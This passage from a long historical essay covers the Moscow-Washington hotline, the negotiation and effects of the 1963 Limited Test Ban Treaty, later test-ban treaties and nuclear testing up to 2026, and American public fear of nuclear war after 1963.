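Miller calls the hotline "a desirable insurance policy", while Simon and Simon concluded in 2017 that it is "a poor channel for crisis negotiations". These judgements are closer than they sound. Miller admits that leaders can ignore the link or use it to deceive or threaten, and he thinks it briefly made the crisis worse on 10 June 1967. The Simons don't suggest getting rid of it.

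Opponents of negotiating by hotline give mostly practical reasons. Exchanging written texts is a cumbersome way to bargain, and in 1967 ambassadors at the United Nations did the detailed work on the ceasefire. Leaders can also exchange messages too quickly to make use of information from other channels. On 10 June 1967 Moscow told Boris Sedov, a KGB officer in Washington, to find out informally how the United States would react if Soviet forces intervened. He asked Raymond Garthoff of the State Department over lunch, but by then Kosygin and Johnson had finished their exchange. If it had gone badly, the Soviet leaders would have made their decision without Garthoff's answer. Allies may also suffer, because two leaders writing to each other within minutes can settle matters that concern a third country before it can object.

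In their 2020 article, the Simons are more favourable. They point out that leaders continued to use the hotline even though, by the late 1960s, both governments had other means of communication that were at least as fast. They attribute this to the message that choosing the hotline sends. A leader who uses it acts as though he trusts his opponent and invites the opponent to do the same, which allows them to believe each other for as long as the crisis lasts. The Simons expect this to work only when both leaders think they are in a crisis, the exchange stays private, and the leaders have no personal trust to fall back on.

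Their best evidence is the change in Kosygin's tone. On 27 May 1967, in an ordinary letter, he had held Johnson responsible for anything Israel might do. On 5 June, over the hotline, he wrote that it was "the duty of all great powers" to end the fighting, and Johnson answered in nearly the same words. But in 2017 the Simons had argued that the Soviet leaders probably drafted this hotline message before the war as a diversion, to gain time for the Arab armies. It contained nothing urgent, and it mentioned only Israel and Egypt although Jordan and Syria had been fighting for hours. Kosygin had also inspected the hotline equipment beforehand and said that he might soon need it.

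Both readings can be right only if Kosygin was pretending. The 2020 article allows for this, since it holds that acting as if one trusts someone has the same consequences as trusting them. That makes the theory hard to test, because almost any civil message would then support it. Another problem is that both crises the article examines ended peacefully through cooperation between the superpowers. The article defends this choice of cases as a reasonable way to begin a line of research, which it is, but these cases can't show that the hotline made the difference. The exchange over Lebanon is also awkward for the theory. In October 1978 Carter asked Brezhnev to use his influence with Syria, and Brezhnev asked Carter to restrain Israel. It was the friendliest exchange of Carter's presidency, and it did not take place in a superpower crisis.

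The record suggests that the hotline worked best when one leader used it to tell the other a fact that he could check or act on, as with the position of the carriers and the attack on the *Liberty*. When the two governments disagreed about what should happen, as they did over Afghanistan, they used it to continue the disagreement. Even with the *Liberty*, American officials also informed the Soviet side through the embassies in both capitals, so Kosygin would probably have heard before long, though the hotline saved time when a delay might have mattered.

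Miller's argument about insurance does not depend on this record, because people buy insurance against events that have not happened yet. Washington and Moscow have had no direct confrontation like that of 1962 since the hotline opened, so nobody knows how it would perform in one. Schelling also wanted communications that would help the two sides limit or end a war, but there are more serious doubts about whether the hotline could do this. A group at Harvard University warned in 1983 that it might not survive "any but the most limited nuclear exchange". The strategic analyst Desmond Ball came to a similar conclusion in 1991. If they were right, the hotline could help with misunderstandings before a war but probably not during the war itself.

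Other governments have evidently thought hotlines worth having. Moscow set up links with Paris in 1966 and London in 1967, North and South Korea opened one in 1971, and Washington and Beijing agreed on one in 1998, long before their September 2026 channel for AI incidents. This is weak evidence that hotlines work, because they cost little and commit their users to nothing, so a government might agree to one without expecting much from it.

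### Upgrades, and the link in 2026

The two governments have replaced the equipment several times. In September 1971 they agreed to add satellite circuits, which were less vulnerable than the telegraph cable, but these entered service only in January 1978. On 17 July 1984 they agreed to add facsimile machines so that leaders could send maps and other images as well as text. These were working by 1986 and replaced the teletypes. Since 1 January 2008 the link has been a dedicated computer network that carries email, and the Simons report that it can also handle chat and video.

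In 1988, a link separate from the leaders' hotline opened between Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. The centers handle routine notifications, such as notices of missile launches. Lists of hotline upgrades sometimes include 1988, but Miller records no major change to the leaders' link that year.

Video would make negotiation easier, as Simon and Simon point out, but it would also bring back the danger of a careless remark, which was the old objection to the telephone.

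The most recent use that the Simons mention was in 2016, when President Barack Obama reportedly warned President Vladimir Putin about Russian interference in the American election. Even this warning may not have gone over the leaders' link, since the two countries had opened a separate hotline for cyber incidents in 2013. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the American and Russian militaries set up a "deconfliction" line to avoid accidental clashes. By that November they had used it once, apart from tests, when American officers called about Russian operations near critical infrastructure in Ukraine, according to Reuters' *U.S., Russia have used their military hotline once so far*.

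Russian officials have given conflicting accounts of whether the leaders' link still works. In November 2024 a reporter asked Dmitry Peskov, Putin's spokesman, about the hotline. TASS's *Moscow-Washington hotline not in use now* (2024) reports him saying that the old line was no longer active and that the two presidents now had a special protected channel, which could carry video, but had had no recent contacts on it. In StratNews Global's *Kremlin says Russia-U.S. hotline for crisis not in use*, his "No" was about the protected channel itself, which would mean only that nobody was using it at the time. The two versions may describe the same thing. If the hotline had video by then, according to the Simons, Peskov's new channel could be the old link with newer equipment.

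The latest statement, from June 2026, is more positive. Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, told the newspaper *Izvestia* that hotlines with Washington existed and were "functional", according to Life.ru's *Горячие линии работают* (2026). He did not specifically mention the 1963 hotline, and he spoke only for the Russian side. He also said that arrangements on ballistic missile launches and large strategic exercises remained in place and that Russia would not dismantle them.

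The hotline most likely still works, but there are no reports of leaders using it since 2016, and it is unclear whether they used it then. It has outlasted much of the diplomacy around it. In October 2026, Ryabkov said that Russia and the United States had no bilateral dialogue on arms control and met only occasionally at international gatherings, according to Говорит Москва's *Рябков указал на отсутствие диалога России и США* (2026).

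## The Limited Test Ban Treaty

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963, about six weeks after the hotline agreement. It forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground explosions remain legal as long as they do not spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the country that sets them off. A party can leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. The treaty has no end date and does not provide for inspections.

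For most of the previous five years, the three governments had been trying to negotiate a comprehensive test ban, which would have covered underground explosions too. They failed because they could not agree on how to check that nobody was testing underground.

### The Geneva experts and the moratorium

Public opposition to testing grew out of fear of fallout, the radioactive dust that an explosion throws into the air. In early 1954, Bravo, an American bomb test in the Pacific, produced a 15-megaton explosion, almost twice as powerful as the bomb's designers had expected. Its fallout contaminated some 5,000 square miles at levels dangerous to human life and reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, one of whom died. The three nuclear powers nevertheless set off 231 explosions in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty,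 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a history with 65 declassified American documents.

At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing, which put Washington under pressure to do the same. President Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, first arranged with Khrushchev for scientists from both sides to study whether a ban could work. The experts met in Geneva that summer and concluded that 170 monitoring stations could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, the force of a thousand tons of TNT, and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They left it unclear who would staff the stations and who would decide when a suspicious event called for an on-site inspection.

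On 22 August 1958, the day after experts meeting in Geneva finished studying how to detect nuclear tests, Eisenhower announced that the United States would suspend testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. Negotiations on a permanent ban opened in Geneva on 31 October, after all three countries had hurried through a last round of tests. The moratorium that followed lasted almost three years, although no treaty required it.

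The scientific agreement did not last as long. Seismic data from American underground tests that autumn seemed to show that small earthquakes were more common than the experts had thought, and harder to tell from explosions. When the Americans presented this in Geneva in January 1959, the Soviet delegates called it a diversion. They had reason to be suspicious, because the US Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. Its work was so secret that no one found the error for several years.

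Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, raised a further difficulty, later called decoupling. A bomb exploded in a large underground cavity shakes the surrounding rock much less than one packed tightly in the ground. In theory, this could make a 100-kiloton explosion look like one of half a kiloton. A panel under the physicist Robert Bacher was sceptical, because hiding even a 10-kiloton test would take a hole of about a million cubic metres, but it could not fault the theory. In July 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, gave him these findings along with the mistaken earthquake figures. Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests".

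The Western governments therefore began to seek a partial ban. They had already proposed one in April 1959 that would cover only the atmosphere up to 50 kilometres, but Khrushchev had rejected it. In February 1960 the United States proposed banning all tests except underground ones that produced a seismic signal below magnitude 4.75, roughly 20 kilotons. The Soviet Union agreed, provided that the parties also observed a moratorium on these smaller tests. By that spring the main questions left were how long the moratorium would last and how many inspections each country would allow. The leaders were to settle both at a summit in Paris in May, but the summit collapsed after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 over its territory on 1 May.

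In July 1960 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, without a veto, and rejected the Western figure of 20. Kennedy's administration lowered this to 12 in 1961, when relations were already worsening over Berlin. On 31 August Khrushchev, whose generals wanted to test, announced that the Soviet Union would resume testing, and it did so the next day. Kennedy waited until the third Soviet test before ordering underground American tests. "What choice did we have?" he asked Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the United Nations. At the end of October the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever.

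The United States resumed atmospheric testing in April 1962. The nuclear powers, which by then included France, carried out 178 tests that year, then a record, according to Kimball and Boese in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*.

### Khrushchev's letter of 19 December 1962

Khrushchev made the first move after the missile crisis. On 19 December 1962 he wrote to Kennedy that he would accept two or three inspections a year. By late 1961 his government had withdrawn an offer of three and was insisting that each country rely on its own instruments. In a reply dated 28 December, Kennedy (1963) said he was encouraged that Khrushchev accepted the principle of inspections, which he thought went "to the heart of a reliable agreement".

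They had not agreed on the number, however, and there seems to have been a misunderstanding about it. Khrushchev believed he was meeting an American offer. According to him, the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told Vasily Kuznetsov on 30 October, two days after the crisis ended, that two to four inspections would be enough. Dean denied it and the interpreter supported him, but there is no American record of the conversation.

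When diplomats met in New York in January 1963, the Americans and the British asked for eight to ten inspections, though Kennedy had secretly authorised his chief arms control official, William Foster, to settle for five. The Soviet side would discuss only two or three, and in March Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he "would add not a single one". He said that the scientists who wanted inspections were helping to bring spies into his country.

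This suspicion had some basis. Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into a closed society. A few months before the March conversation, the KGB had caught Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer who was passing secrets to the West. Khrushchev also had something to hide. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

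### What an inspection was worth

Each year the monitoring stations would record some shocks that analysts could not confidently identify as earthquakes or explosions, and inspectors would visit a share of these. In 1960, American officials chose 20 inspections a year because they wanted to sample about 20% of the unidentified events in the Soviet Union, which implies that they expected about 100 a year.

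Suppose that the Soviet Union secretly carried out five tests in a year and that inspectors picked 20 of the 100 events at random. Each test would have an 80% chance of escaping a visit, so the chance that all five escaped would be 0.8^5, or about 33%. The inspectors would therefore have about a 67% chance of reaching at least one. With three inspections instead of 20, each test would have a 97% chance of escaping, and the chance of reaching at least one would fall to 1 − 0.97^5, or about 14%.

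With *N* unidentified events, *n* inspections and *k* secret tests, the chance that inspectors visit at least one test is roughly 1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*k*. The table shows this chance for the numbers of inspections the two sides discussed, assuming 100 events and five tests.

| Inspections a year | Who was willing to accept them | Chance of visiting at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | United States and Britain, 1960 | 67% |
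| 12 | United States and Britain, 1961 | 47% |
| 8–10 | United States and Britain, January 1963 | 34–41% |
| 5 | Kennedy's private minimum, January 1963 | 23% |
| 2–3 | Soviet Union, December 1962 | 10–14% |

These figures depend heavily on the number of unidentified events. Kistiakowsky had warned Eisenhower in 1959 that the Soviet Union had about 1,715 seismic events a year at least as strong as a half-kiloton explosion. Twenty random inspections would cover little more than 1% of those, and the chance of reaching one of five tests would be about 6%. But by the summer of 1962 an American research programme, Project Vela, had found that small earthquakes that could be mistaken for explosions were less common than this. If the true number of unidentified events was 50 instead of 100, ten inspections would be as effective as 20 had seemed before. The United States could therefore lower its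 demand without necessarily accepting a greater risk.

Inspectors might also visit the site of a test and still fail to prove that a test took place. Harold Brown, a scientific adviser to the American negotiators, wrote in December 1959 that an inspection had only a "very small" chance of success. If inspectors recognised half the tests they visited, the 67% would drop to 41% and the 14% to about 7%.

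However, nobody would have chosen the inspection sites at random. Seismologists can estimate where a shock occurred and often how deep it was, so they could have ruled out earthquakes far too deep for any drill to reach. Allen Dulles, the CIA director, told officials in June 1959 that intelligence could fairly easily spot the earth-moving needed for an underground test. The statistician John Tukey was working on how to choose inspections to get the most out of them. If such methods had narrowed the 100 events to 20 suspicious ones, including all five tests, three inspections would have had a better than even chance of reaching a test. A careful cheater might have made the choice harder by testing in an earthquake zone and disguising the digging.

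Inspection was mainly meant to discourage cheating, so it did not have to be certain of detecting every test. Christian Herter, then acting Secretary of State, told colleagues in 1959 that Eisenhower wanted only "a reasonable level of deterrence". A country also usually needs a series of tests to develop a weapon. If it carried out 20 secret tests in one year, three random inspections that year would have a 46% chance of reaching at least one.

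By January 1963 the real gap was between Kennedy's five inspections and Khrushchev's three. On these assumptions, that meant 23% versus 14%, a difference unlikely to have decided the matter. Burr and Montford think other problems would have blocked a treaty even if the two sides had agreed on a number. The two sides had not agreed on how inspections would work, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, opposed a treaty that banned small underground tests because they thought it would invite cheating. Conservatives in both American parties were already attacking the administration's terms as too weak.

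Leaving out underground tests made inspections on Soviet soil unnecessary. An explosion in the open air produces sound waves, a flash and radioactive debris that the wind carries across borders, so other countries could detect it and distinguish it from an earthquake. American acoustic sensors had picked up the Soviet test of 1 September 1961 almost as soon as it happened. Two days later Kennedy and Macmillan proposed a ban on atmospheric tests that each country would monitor with its own equipment. There was some doubt about detecting explosions far out in space, and Robert McNamara later recalled military men arguing that the Soviet Union might test behind the moon, but monitoring space did not require access to Soviet territory either.

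### The Moscow talks

In April 1963 Kennedy and Macmillan proposed sending senior envoys to Moscow, and Khrushchev agreed. Kennedy announced the talks in his American University speech on 10 June and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor who had met Khrushchev secretly several times, influenced the speech and supplied some of its language. Khrushchev called it the best speech by an American president since Roosevelt.

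On 2 July, in East Berlin, Khrushchev said for the first time since the crisis that he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. He also asked for a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. The State Department could not tell from his wording whether he would insist on both.

The American envoy, W. Averell Harriman, had dealt with Khrushchev before and had wide discretion. He and the British envoy, Lord Hailsham, met Khrushchev on 15 July and began by asking for a comprehensive ban. Khrushchev now refused to allow even one inspection. He compared Western promises not to spy to a cat's promise to eat only the mice in a room and leave the bacon. Carl Kaysen, a member of the delegation, recalled that nobody answered when the Americans telephoned Soviet geophysicists they knew, who would have had to advise on underground tests. He saw this as another sign that a comprehensive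 ban was out of reach.

The envoys and Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, then wrote a limited treaty in only ten days. The US Atomic Energy Commission wanted a clause allowing explosions for engineering work such as digging canals, but the negotiators dropped it because Khrushchev thought the public would not understand an exception. Harriman put off the non-aggression pact by saying Washington and London had to consult their allies, and only the communiqué mentioned it.

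The right to withdraw was harder to agree on. The White House needed it to win over the Senate, and Harriman wanted the text to refer to nuclear explosions by other countries, which could mean Chinese tests to Washington and meant French tests to Moscow. Gromyko rejected any mention of nuclear explosions, possibly because it might have suggested that Washington was pressing Moscow to act against the Chinese programme. They settled on "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject, a phrase that could hardly mean anything except nuclear explosions but did not mention them. The negotiators finished on 25 July.

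### Fallout, China, West Germany and the crisis

Fallout best explains what the treaty banned, but it does not explain why Khrushchev accepted a ban in July 1963. The three forbidden environments are the ones in which tests caused the most public alarm, and the rule about debris applies the same concern to underground tests. However, people had been protesting about fallout since 1954, and Khrushchev had still rejected bans on atmospheric testing in 1959, 1961 and 1962.

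Kimball and Boese attribute much of this to the missile crisis, writing that afterwards both governments were eager to ease tensions and calm public fears. Khrushchev's December letter supports them, since in it he reversed his position on inspection less than eight weeks after the crisis ended. Kennedy and Khrushchev had also mentioned nuclear weapons and disarmament in their letters of 28 October, so the subject was part of the settlement from the start.

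After the crisis, however, the two leaders pursued a comprehensive ban, and they failed to get it for the same reason as before. The United States and Britain had already presented a draft of the limited treaty on 27 August 1962, seven weeks before Kennedy learned of the missiles in Cuba. They already had practical reasons to want it. That summer McNamara had advised Kennedy that a comprehensive ban would probably favour the United States, which was ahead in smaller, more efficient weapons, and that a ban limited to the atmosphere would let it keep testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating.

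China fits the timing of Khrushchev's change of mind better. His quarrel with the Chinese leadership was approaching an open break, and a Chinese delegation under Deng Xiaoping was in Moscow for bitter talks at about the same time as Harriman. An agreement with the West would once have badly damaged Beijing's trust in him, but by July 1963 little of that trust remained. Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted to isolate China as the one country refusing to cooperate on an emotional subject. Gromyko's wife made a similar point to the American ambassador at a reception, saying the treaty would make it possible to call China to account when it tested its first bomb.

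Kennedy had his own reasons to worry about China. He told reporters in March 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and his advisers hoped that a ban would put pressure on China. Harriman had instructions to find out whether Moscow would consider joint action against the Chinese programme. Khrushchev did not respond to Harriman's hints and said that China would be "more restrained" once it had the bomb, so Khrushchev may have wanted to embarrass the Chinese more than to stop them. However, most of this evidence is American guesswork about Soviet motives.

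The Soviet government was more afraid of a nuclear-armed West Germany. It especially disliked an American plan for a Multilateral Force, a fleet of nuclear-armed ships that several NATO countries, including West Germany, would run jointly. State Department analysts had suggested as early as 1958 that Moscow saw a test ban as a way to stop other countries from getting the bomb without giving up much itself. But the 1963 treaty did not cover the Multilateral Force. The West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, was angry about the treaty for a different reason: it might imply recognition of East Germany. Fear of West Germany probably gave Moscow a lasting reason to want some kind of test ban, but it does not explain why Moscow accepted this one in 1963.

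The crisis probably hastened the treaty, though less directly than it hastened the hotline. It gave Kennedy and Khrushchev a reason to keep writing to each other and to seek a visible success, and the American University speech came out of that effort. But the text, the American interest in it and the pressure over fallout all existed before October 1962. If the Soviet Union had stayed on good terms with China, the crisis might well have produced only another failed round of talks about inspections.

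### The Joint Chiefs' price and the results

Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve the treaty and did not think he could get them if the Joint Chiefs testified against it. In April 1963 the Chiefs had said that the United States could keep its lead in nuclear weapons only by testing energetically "in all environments". In August they agreed to support the treaty on four conditions, which became known as the safeguards:

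- an "aggressive" programme of underground tests;
- continued support for the nuclear weapons laboratories;
- readiness to resume testing in the atmosphere if national security required it;
- better equipment for monitoring nuclear activity abroad.

Kaysen, who had been in Moscow with Harriman, called this a "high price". The third condition alone meant keeping ships, aircraft, laboratories and staff ready until Congress ended the programme in 1993, which cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September 1963, when Kennedy needed 66 votes, and it took effect on 10 October.

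The treaty succeeded best at reducing fallout. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain never tested in the atmosphere again. France and China refused to sign, and Burr and Montford count 50 French atmospheric tests in the South Pacific by the mid-1970s and 23 Chinese ones between 1964 and 1980. These were few compared with the hundreds the other powers had carried out, and nobody has tested in the atmosphere since then. The number of lives this saved is uncertain. A 2001 American government study tentatively estimated that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States.

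The treaty did little to slow the development of nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union tested underground for almost three more decades, and Burr and Montford argue that the treaty helped them do so by making such tests routine. It also removed much of the public pressure for a comprehensive ban. The treaty had such limited effect partly because of the bargain with the Joint Chiefs, who would not have supported a treaty that threatened their testing programme. A stricter treaty might have done more, but the Senate probably would not have approved one in 1963.

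The treaty was a weak way to stop new countries from getting the bomb, since they could refuse to sign or test underground. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964. Some of Kennedy's advisers had expected the treaty to have little effect on the spread of nuclear weapons but thought it "worth a try".

### From the Non-Proliferation Treaty to a comprehensive ban

In February 1963 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency predicted that a test ban would not seriously hinder the spread of nuclear weapons, but would improve the chances of other measures that might. This was a good forecast. In Moscow, Harriman raised a separate agreement on the spread of weapons, but the subject was tied to the planned Multilateral Force, and talks moved ahead only after Washington dropped it.

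The result was the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept international inspection of their nuclear materials. The five countries that had tested before 1967 promise not to help others get nuclear weapons, and to negotiate in good faith to end the arms race. In the preamble, the parties recall the 1963 treaty's pledge to seek an end to all test explosions "for all time". Supporters of a comprehensive ban still cite this language. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation preparing to enforce such a ban, quoted the preamble at the United Nations in September 2025.

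The United States and the Soviet Union signed the more modest Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It limits underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. This left plenty of room for developing new warheads. Seismic detection did not require so high a limit, since American officials had thought in 1960 that they could police one of about 20 kilotons.

The treaty nevertheless revived the dispute over verification. Large explosions were easy to detect, but their force was hard to measure from a distance because the strength of the signal depends on the surrounding rock. During Ronald Reagan's presidency the treaty was stuck in the Senate amid accusations that the Soviet Union was exceeding the limit, as a post collected in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* recounts. In 1988, a quarter of a century after Khrushchev had refused to allow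 even one inspection visit, American and Soviet scientists visited each other's test sites and measured explosions there. The treaty took effect in December 1990.

The end of the Cold War revived efforts to ban all nuclear tests. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992. In November 1993 the UN General Assembly asked the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, to draft a treaty, and talks began in January 1994. According to IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), a history by an international federation of doctors opposed to nuclear weapons, the talks made serious progress only after NPT members agreed in 1995 to extend that treaty indefinitely. France and China said they needed a few more tests first. The conference required consensus and did not reach it, so supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996 by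 158 votes to 3. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, President Bill Clinton signed it two weeks later with the pen that Kennedy had used for the 1963 treaty.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) forbids all nuclear explosions, however small. It deals with the inspection problem in two ways. An international network records seismic waves, sound in the air and oceans, and radioactive particles, and sends the data to all member states. Once the treaty is in force, members will also be able to request an on-site inspection of a suspicious event. The network is designed to have 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The total happens to match the number of control posts that the Geneva experts recommended in 1958.

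But the treaty can enter into force only after 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the countries. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed without ratifying. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified the treaty but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

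### Nuclear testing in 2026

| Treaty | What it limits | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | In force; no atmospheric test by anyone since 1980 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The spread of nuclear weapons | In force, but four countries outside it have the bomb |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | American and Russian underground tests above 150 kilotons | In force since 1990, with no announced tests to limit since 1992 |
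| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | All nuclear explosions | Not in force, but widely observed |

Countries have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, but fewer than a dozen in the past thirty years. The last confirmed nuclear explosion was North Korea's in September 2017. Support for the comprehensive ban is still growing slowly. On 7 July 2026, Tonga became the 179th country to ratify it, according to *Country Profiles* from the CTBTO, the treaty's organisation in Vienna. The monitoring network has 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337, according to the CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation*.

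The largest nuclear powers, however, are less committed to the ban than they were. In autumn 2025 President Donald Trump said he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear what he meant. In *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, a podcast discussion, Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out that the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads, and that some people thought he meant missiles. In September 2026 Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, said the administration had taken no active steps towards explosive tests that year but was probably still exploring its options (Arms Control Association, *The CTBT at 30*, 2026).

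The Russian government blames Washington for the fact that the 1996 treaty is not in force, the newspaper *Kommersant* reported in September 2026.

A new American underground test would violate the 1963 treaty only if radioactive debris crossed a border, and the 1974 treaty only if its yield exceeded 150 kilotons. The main legal obstacle would be the American signature on the 1996 treaty, since a signatory is normally expected not to defeat a treaty's purpose. In practice, restraint on underground testing depends on voluntary moratoria, as it did between 1958 and 1961. The present moratoria have lasted much longer, but a government could end its own just as quickly.

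There is also a practical argument against a new test. Experts interviewed by Defense News expected other countries to follow with their own tests and catch up with American knowledge (Losey, 2025). The United States has carried out more than half of all nuclear tests, so its rivals would probably have more to learn. In 1962, McNamara gave Kennedy a similar reason for a comprehensive ban.

The American government justifies its position partly by accusing China and Russia of secretly carrying out very small tests. In early 2026 it alleged that China had conducted one at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. The available seismic data are inconclusive, according to the Arms Control Association, and nobody has independently confirmed the accusations. Monitoring is much better than it was in Kennedy's time. In 1960 negotiators worried about detecting tests below about 20 kilotons, but by 2003 a test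 above one kiloton was very likely to be detected anywhere, according to Burr and Montford. It may still be impossible, however, to tell a very small nuclear test from a chemical explosion or an earthquake without visiting the site.

Decoupling is also still a concern. On 30 September 2026 the NNSA, the American agency responsible for nuclear warheads, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). Trevithick (2026) reported that the experiment imitated a decoupled explosion, the kind of evasion that Latter described in 1959.

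The organisation in Vienna is practising inspections that it cannot yet carry out. In November 2026 Floyd told *Kommersant* about an exercise in Namibia with about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia. One group planted evidence of an imaginary nuclear test, without using any nuclear material. Other participants played the inspectors, the inspected country and the countries that had requested the inspection.

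Governments could also arrange visits without waiting for the treaty. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the NNSA, suggested that the United States, Russia and China bring radiation detectors to each other's subcritical experiments, in which scientists use explosives on nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The detectors could confirm that no such reaction took place. In October 2026 the Trump administration was pressing China to agree to reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026).

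## Public fear of nuclear war after 1963

By the time the three powers signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in August 1963, Americans were much less worried about a world war than they had been two years earlier. Over the next fifteen years, most of them stopped paying attention to nuclear weapons, although they still thought nuclear war was possible. Pollsters asked separate questions about whether people expected war and how much attention they paid to it, and the answers followed different trends.

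### Expecting war and thinking about it

Gallup repeatedly asked Americans whether they thought the country was "likely to get into another world war in the next 5 years", and *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* (Smith, 2003) collects the answers. In September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, 53% said yes. In April 1963 only 24% did, and only 5% expected a war within a year, the lowest figure of the 1950s and 1960s. The April poll came two months before the hotline agreement and four months before the test ban, so neither can have caused the fall.

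Smith attributes the fall in public fear of nuclear war to the outcome of the missile crisis. This is probably right in part, but the fall seems to have started earlier. In Gallup polls, the share of respondents who saw much danger of world war fell from 49% in the summer of 1961 to 37% in early June 1962, more than four months before the crisis.

No national poll shows how many people expected war during the last week of October 1962. The best substitute is a study of two Illinois communities, where the National Opinion Research Center reinterviewed 547 people between 27 October and 4 November. Of these, 65% said they had thought about the atomic bomb or fallout in the previous week, compared with just over a quarter that spring. But 45% said the Cuban situation had made war less likely, while 28% said it had made war more likely. Most of the interviewing days came after Khrushchev had agreed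 to withdraw the missiles, so some of these answers may reflect relief.

Public attention to nuclear war fell later and further. Gallup also asked, "What do you think is the most important problem facing the country today?" In November 1962, 72% of the answers were about foreign affairs, including 31% about Cuba and 21% about the general threat of war. By June 1964, only 20% were about foreign affairs. In 1969 Gallup asked for the "two or three most important problems", and 63% of people mentioned Vietnam while 2% mentioned nuclear war. The historian Paul Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), the best-known study of the subject, reports the 1969 result.

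Boyer also cites a more dramatic drop, from 64% of Americans naming war as the nation's most urgent problem in 1959 to 16% in 1965. These figures are probably not comparable, because they come from different surveys. The first seems to come from research by the pollster Hadley Cantril, who asked people about their worries and fears for their country's future, according to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Cantril (1965)*. People asked about their fears are more likely to mention war than people asked about current problems. In Gallup's polls from the summer of 1960, all foreign problems together made up only 46 to 60% of the answers. Attention to nuclear war did collapse, but by less than Boyer's comparison suggests.

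Americans' expectation of nuclear war was steadier. The sociologist Jiri Nehnevajsa ran surveys for the federal civil defence authorities, and *Some Issues in Emergency Management* (Nehnevajsa, 1987) reports that his index of the perceived likelihood of nuclear war stayed between 0.415 and 0.469 in six surveys over 24 years. The series apparently began around 1963, so it would have missed the earlier fall. *Americans' Views on Civil Defense in the Cold War Context* (Nehnevajsa, 1966) helps explain how people could keep expecting war but do little about it. Support for civil defence had stayed at two-thirds or more through the missile crisis and the test ban, but people acted on it only when the threat seemed acute. The fear could also return quickly. When the power failed across the north-eastern United States on 9 November 1965, many people assumed that a nuclear war had begun.

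### The movement before and after the treaty

The leading American group against testing was the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), founded in 1957. In May 1960 thousands attended its rally at Madison Square Garden in New York, and 5,000 of them then marched to the United Nations. Women Strike for Peace, which started in 1961, soon brought out 50,000 women in 60 cities. In February 1962 some 5,000 students went to Washington to demonstrate and lobby. British marches linked to the nuclear weapons centre at Aldermaston drew as many as 150,000 people, according to Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*.

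The American groups shrank quickly after the treaty. The Student Peace Union had attracted hundreds of delegates to its national conventions, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and it disbanded. SANE survived by shifting its focus to Vietnam. At a July 1966 board meeting, nuclear tests and disarmament were item nine on an agenda otherwise devoted to the war and related matters, and in 1969 the group dropped "Nuclear" from its name.

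The test ban did not end protest everywhere at once. The decline came later abroad, where Easter marches grew from about 200,000 people in 13 countries in 1962 to half a million in 20 countries by 1964.

### Boyer's explanations

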